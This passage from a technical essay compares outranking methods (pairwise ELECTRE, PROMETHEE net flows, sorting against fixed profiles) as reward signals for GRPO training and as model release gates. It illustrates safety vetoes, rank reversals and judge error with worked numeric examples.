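The problem gets worse with a fourth response, S, which scores 80 on helpfulness, 80 on accuracy and 55 on safety. P outranks S, because it is only 35 points less safe and the veto threshold is 40. S outranks Q and R in the same way. The usable pairs are now P over S, S over Q, S over R, and Q over R. A reward that fits all of them must rank the responses P, S, Q, R, which is the order the weighted sum gives (78.5, 75.0, 73.5 and 69.0). The developers left out the comparison between P and Q, but the fitted reward still ranks P above Q, because P outranks S and S outranks Q. DPO has the same weakness, because it uses the model's own probabilities as a score for each response.

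A large training set would contain many responses like S, so a veto on the gap between two responses would probably fail under this kind of training. This argument rests on the arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Research on fitting rewards to preferences supports the more general point that a fitted reward ranks every response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the standard way of fitting a reward model is closely connected to the Borda count, the voting rule behind win-rate leaderboards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that accepts incomplete or cyclic preferences but still gives every response one number. Its rankings break two principles of fair voting less often than the standard linear model's do.

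### Pairwise ELECTRE

Developers who want to use ELECTRE with GRPO could reward each response with the number of responses it outranks minus the number that outrank it:

| Group | P | S | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 0 | – | +1 | −1 |
| P, S, Q and R | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

In the first group, GRPO would encourage Q, discourage R and do neither to P, so the veto removes P's advantage without penalizing P. Adding S then reverses the order of P and Q. P gains a point for outranking S, and Q loses one because S outranks it.

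Judge errors also matter more in pairwise comparisons than in comparisons with a fixed standard. If each safety score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

### PROMETHEE net flows within a group

PROMETHEE always produces a complete ranking, so each response's net flow within its group could serve as its reward. But Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, write the net flow as a weighted sum:

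φ(a) = Σ wₖφₖ(a)

Here φₖ(a) is the net flow of option a on criterion k alone. With the earlier preference threshold of 20, P has flows of +1 on helpfulness, +0.875 on accuracy and −1 on safety. Their weighted sum is P's net flow, 0.56, so the two positive flows more than offset the negative one.

*Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality* (2025) proposes measuring how much information net flows discard by calculating the share of all pairwise preferences that cancel out. For P, Q and R this share is 43%, which includes everything that Q and R gain over P by being safer.

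Adding other responses to the group can also reverse a ranking based on net flows. Q beats R when they are the only two responses. If the group also contains six refusals that score 100 on safety and 0 on everything else, R's net flow is 0.57 and Q's is 0.55. Both responses beat the refusals by far more than 20 points on helpfulness and accuracy, so Q's lead over R on those criteria makes no difference in the comparisons with refusals. But Q's 20-point safety deficit against a refusal counts in full, while R's 10-point deficit counts only half.

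Using net flows as a reward also makes it unclear what training is optimizing. The flows in a group add up to zero, so the average reward stays at zero however good the responses become. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a reward term with a constant total can't change the group's average reward. GRPO still responds to the term and multiplies it by K/(K − 1) in a group of K responses, which is a 14% increase in a group of eight. They also show that when rewards come from comparing pairs, GRPO's update may not be the gradient of any objective, in which case training isn't increasing any fixed quantity.

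In the earlier cycle, X outranked Y, Y outranked Z and Z outranked X. A model that mostly wrote Y would get a higher reward for X. Once it mostly wrote X, it would get a higher reward for Z, and once it mostly wrote Z, it would get a higher reward for Y again. This cycling can't happen when net flows match a weighted sum, but then PROMETHEE adds nothing beyond that sum. Gao and colleagues ran their experiments on rewards for diverse answers, so it is still unknown how serious the problem would be with net flows.

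#### The closest test

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing net flows in *Tournament-GRPO*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. In one version, a judge compared all 28 pairs in each group of eight reports, and each report's reward was its share of wins. Without ties, a win share of w corresponds to a net flow of 2w − 1, so GRPO would treat the two alike. However, the judge used a rubric to compare whole reports, without applying weights or thresholds to separate criteria, and there was no veto.

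These are the overall scores on a benchmark of research tasks, where the untrained model scored 32.1:

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores, added up | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric scores, normalized separately (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best of ten tournament settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Win shares clearly beat summed rubric scores, but after two passes they scored about the same as GDPO. The tournaments, in which winners advance to further rounds, did best, though their results after two passes ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 depending on the settings. More rounds of judging didn't reliably help. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so the scores may favor methods that fit its biases. However, Yang and colleagues report that tournaments remained effective with other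 judges.

This is reasonable evidence that relative rewards can train a model, but we can learn little about safety from it, because the benchmark measures qualities like readability and insight. Yang and colleagues also warn that you can't tell from a tournament reward whether training has converged, since each report's reward depends on the reports it is compared with.

### Sorting against fixed profiles

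Sorting avoids most of these problems. Suppose developers set one boundary at 60 for helpfulness, 60 for accuracy and 50 for safety. They keep the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as votes, require a concordance of 0.7, and set a safety veto of 25. A response passes if it outranks the boundary:

| Response | Criteria on which it reaches the boundary | Concordance | Points below the safety boundary | Result |
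|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (95, 90, 20) | Helpfulness, accuracy | 0.8 | 30 | Rejected by the veto |
| Q (70, 75, 80) | All three | 1.0 | None | Passes |
| R (60, 70, 90) | All three | 1.0 | None | Passes |

As in the earlier sorting example, the veto sets an absolute floor, equal to the boundary minus the veto threshold. Here the floor is 50 − 25 = 25, and in Ersek Uyanık's version of the formula a score of exactly 25 also triggers the veto. A boundary of 40 and a threshold of 15 would give the same floor.

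The votes also reduce to a simple rule. A response passes if it scores at least 60 on helpfulness, more than 25 on safety, and either at least 60 on accuracy or at least 50 on safety. Helpfulness is required because, as before, no majority is possible without it. Developers could write this rule without knowing about outranking. Writing it out shows that the safety boundary of 50 matters only when accuracy is below 60.

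This simplicity is an advantage because the full method has many settings. Ersek Uyanık counts 3n + np + 1 settings for n criteria and p classes, or 16 for three criteria and two classes. The example needs only eight: three weights, three boundary scores, a concordance level and a veto threshold.

#### A class as a reward

If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, GRPO gives P an advantage of −1.41 and gives Q and R +0.71 each. There are still no rank reversals, but training doesn't favor Q or R over the other. The training signal also weakens as the model improves, because more groups contain only passing responses.

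More classes would help, but developers would have to set more boundaries. They could also use the credibility that a response outranks the boundary, a number from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the group. That would distinguish some failing responses from others, but Q and R would both get 1.

#### Mistakes near the boundary

Requiring a majority of votes gives some protection against judge errors. Suppose a response deserves to pass on all three criteria, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it on each. A rule requiring a pass on all three would reject it 27% of the time. Leaving aside mistaken vetoes, the majority rule would reject it 11% of the time, because the response still passes if the judge's only error is on accuracy or safety.

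The same leniency lets some bad responses through. A response that scores 90 on helpfulness, 10 on accuracy and 90 on safety passes with a concordance of 0.7, though a veto on accuracy would stop it.

R is also less secure than the table suggests, because its helpfulness score of 60 is exactly on the boundary. If the judge's errors are symmetric, R would fall below the boundary and fail about half the time. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5, an indifference threshold of five points would reduce this to about 16%. But as Ersek Uyanık notes, an indifference threshold only lowers the boundary under the pessimistic rule, so the developers might as well set it at 55.

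### Sorting, then adding

Developers can restore the difference between Q and R by scoring responses in the passing class with the weighted sum, which gives Q 73.5 and R 69.0. If rejected responses get 0, then P, Q and R get the same rewards as with the simple safety gate.

Other responses can't change this order as long as the scales stay fixed and the developers assign classes before any normalization. The most similar design that has been tested, Yu and colleagues' mask for essential criteria, normalizes first. Their formula caps scores when every response in a group falls below the threshold, so normalization can't give any of them full credit. But the best of these responses still rises to 0.5, the lowest score that counts as partly meeting a criterion. If the rubric has only one essential criterion, that response keeps its reward even though it failed.

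Among the responses that pass, a high score on one criterion can still compensate for a low score on another. A response that scores 100 on helpfulness and accuracy and 26 on safety would earn 85.2 and beat Q. A second boundary could put such responses in a middle class. For example, with a boundary of (60, 60, 70) and the same veto, a response would need a safety score above 45 to reach the top class, as Q and R would. If the developers also added 100 points for each class, Q and R would beat every response in the middle class.

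The weighted sum shouldn't rank responses within the rejected class. Suppose every response in a group fails the veto, including P and one that scores 60, 60 and 24. The second is closer to passing, but its weighted sum is 52.8 and P's is 78.5, so training would favor P, the more dangerous response. Ordering vetoed responses by safety alone, as the lexical reward does below its floor, would fix this. Responses that fail only for lack of votes, such as refusals, would need their own class above the vetoed ones.

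*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a different way to rank the answers that pass. A program first checks which answers are correct, and a judge then reads all the correct ones together and sorts them into tiers. Each correct answer's bonus depends on how many of the other correct answers it beats, so wrong answers can't affect it. With one answer in the top tier, two in the middle and one at the bottom, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, before the method subtracts their average.

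A veto also has to apply to the final reward, not just to part of it as in RUBAS. The "hard veto" in *OG-Rank* (2025) has the same weakness, because it only lowers one of five rubric scores to its minimum of −3 before the weighted sum. With equal weights, a response with a catastrophic safety failure and perfect scores elsewhere would still get 9 out of 15.

### The four designs side by side

| Design | Blocks compensation? | Avoids rank reversal? | Leaves a learning signal? | Tolerates judge error? | Tested as a reward? |
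|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ELECTRE | Only within a pair | No | Little or none for incomparable responses | Poorly near thresholds, where two scores can be wrong | Apparently not |
| PROMETHEE net flows | No | No | Yes, unless responses tie | Fairly well, since large errors have a capped effect | Only a relative, the share of wins |
| Sorting alone | Yes, for scores below a veto floor | Yes | Not when all responses share a class | Poorly near boundaries, though votes forgive some errors | Only simpler pass-or-fail rewards |
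| Sorting, then adding | Below a veto floor, but not above it | Yes, with fixed scales | Yes, if rejected responses have their own rule | As for sorting alone | Only relatives, such as Yu and colleagues' mask |

Sorting followed by a sum looks like the most promising of the four designs for training, but most of its strengths come from the fixed floor, which a simple gate also has. Outranking adds the majority rule, and no experiment has yet shown that this rule improves a trained model.

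### Outranking elsewhere in machine learning

Researchers have used genuine outranking methods in machine learning, but apparently not as training rewards. *Systèmes du LIA à DEFT'13* (2017) describes an early example, an entry in a 2013 text-mining contest. Several classifiers scored the possible categories for a recipe, and ELECTRE combined the scores, treating each classifier as a criterion and vetoing any category that one classifier rated much lower than another category. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) uses PROMETHEE to rank finished models that turn text into numbers. *Electre Tree A Machine Learning Approach to Infer Electre Tri B Parameters* (2020) instead uses machine learning to find the settings for a sorting method.

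*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest case to AI alignment. It trains a network to score possible actions on six values, including curiosity, safety and fairness, and then uses PROMETHEE to rank the actions according to a person's stated priorities. In a test with 40 people and 11 household scenarios, its first choice matched the person's 46% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-5, the best language model tested.

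PROMETHEE may have contributed little to the system's results. Its preference function here is nearly a straight line over the possible range of scores, so a weighted sum would probably have produced similar rankings. The study's main comparisons removed other parts of the system but always kept PROMETHEE. The system also has no veto.

### Release decisions

A release decision needs a class, such as "release" or "hold back", not a gradient. Sorting's main disadvantage, its weak learning signal, therefore doesn't matter for a release gate.

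Developers could make the decision with a separate threshold for each hazard or with a composite safety index. The following figures are invented. Three candidate models have taken tests on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and each score is the percentage of prompts the model handled safely. The composite index is the average, and a model needs 75 to pass. The separate thresholds are all 70. The sorting rule uses a boundary of 70 on every test, equal votes, a concordance level of 0.6 and a veto threshold of 15:

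| Model | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Self-harm | Composite index | Separate thresholds | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 48 | 80, passes | Fails | Fails on the veto |
| 2 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 71, fails | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 66 | 82, passes | Fails | Passes |

The composite index would release Model 1, which mishandles more than half of the self-harm prompts, and hold back Model 2, which meets every standard. An index like this can show whether models are getting safer overall, but it is a poor gate if nobody thinks resisting cyberattacks makes up for failing people at risk of self-harm.

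Separate thresholds are an extreme case of sorting. With a concordance level of 1 and no indifference threshold, a model has to reach the boundary on every criterion. Lowering the level to 0.6 lets Model 3 through, because it falls only four points short on one test. The lower level makes sense if the boundary of 70 is a target and the floor of 55 is the real limit. If 70 is the minimum that the developers consider safe, they should use separate thresholds.

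Incomparability is also more useful for a release gate than in training, because a release committee has time to investigate when the sorting rules disagree. For example, Model 1 fails under the pessimistic rule but passes under the optimistic one, because it is better than the boundary on two tests out of three.

Developers can also measure a release candidate much more precisely than a single response. If the self-harm test has 400 prompts, Model 2's score of 70 has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so its true rate could easily be 67%. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.7. To be confident that a model meets the standard, developers could require it to clear the threshold by two standard errors. Model 2 would then fail with either number of prompts.
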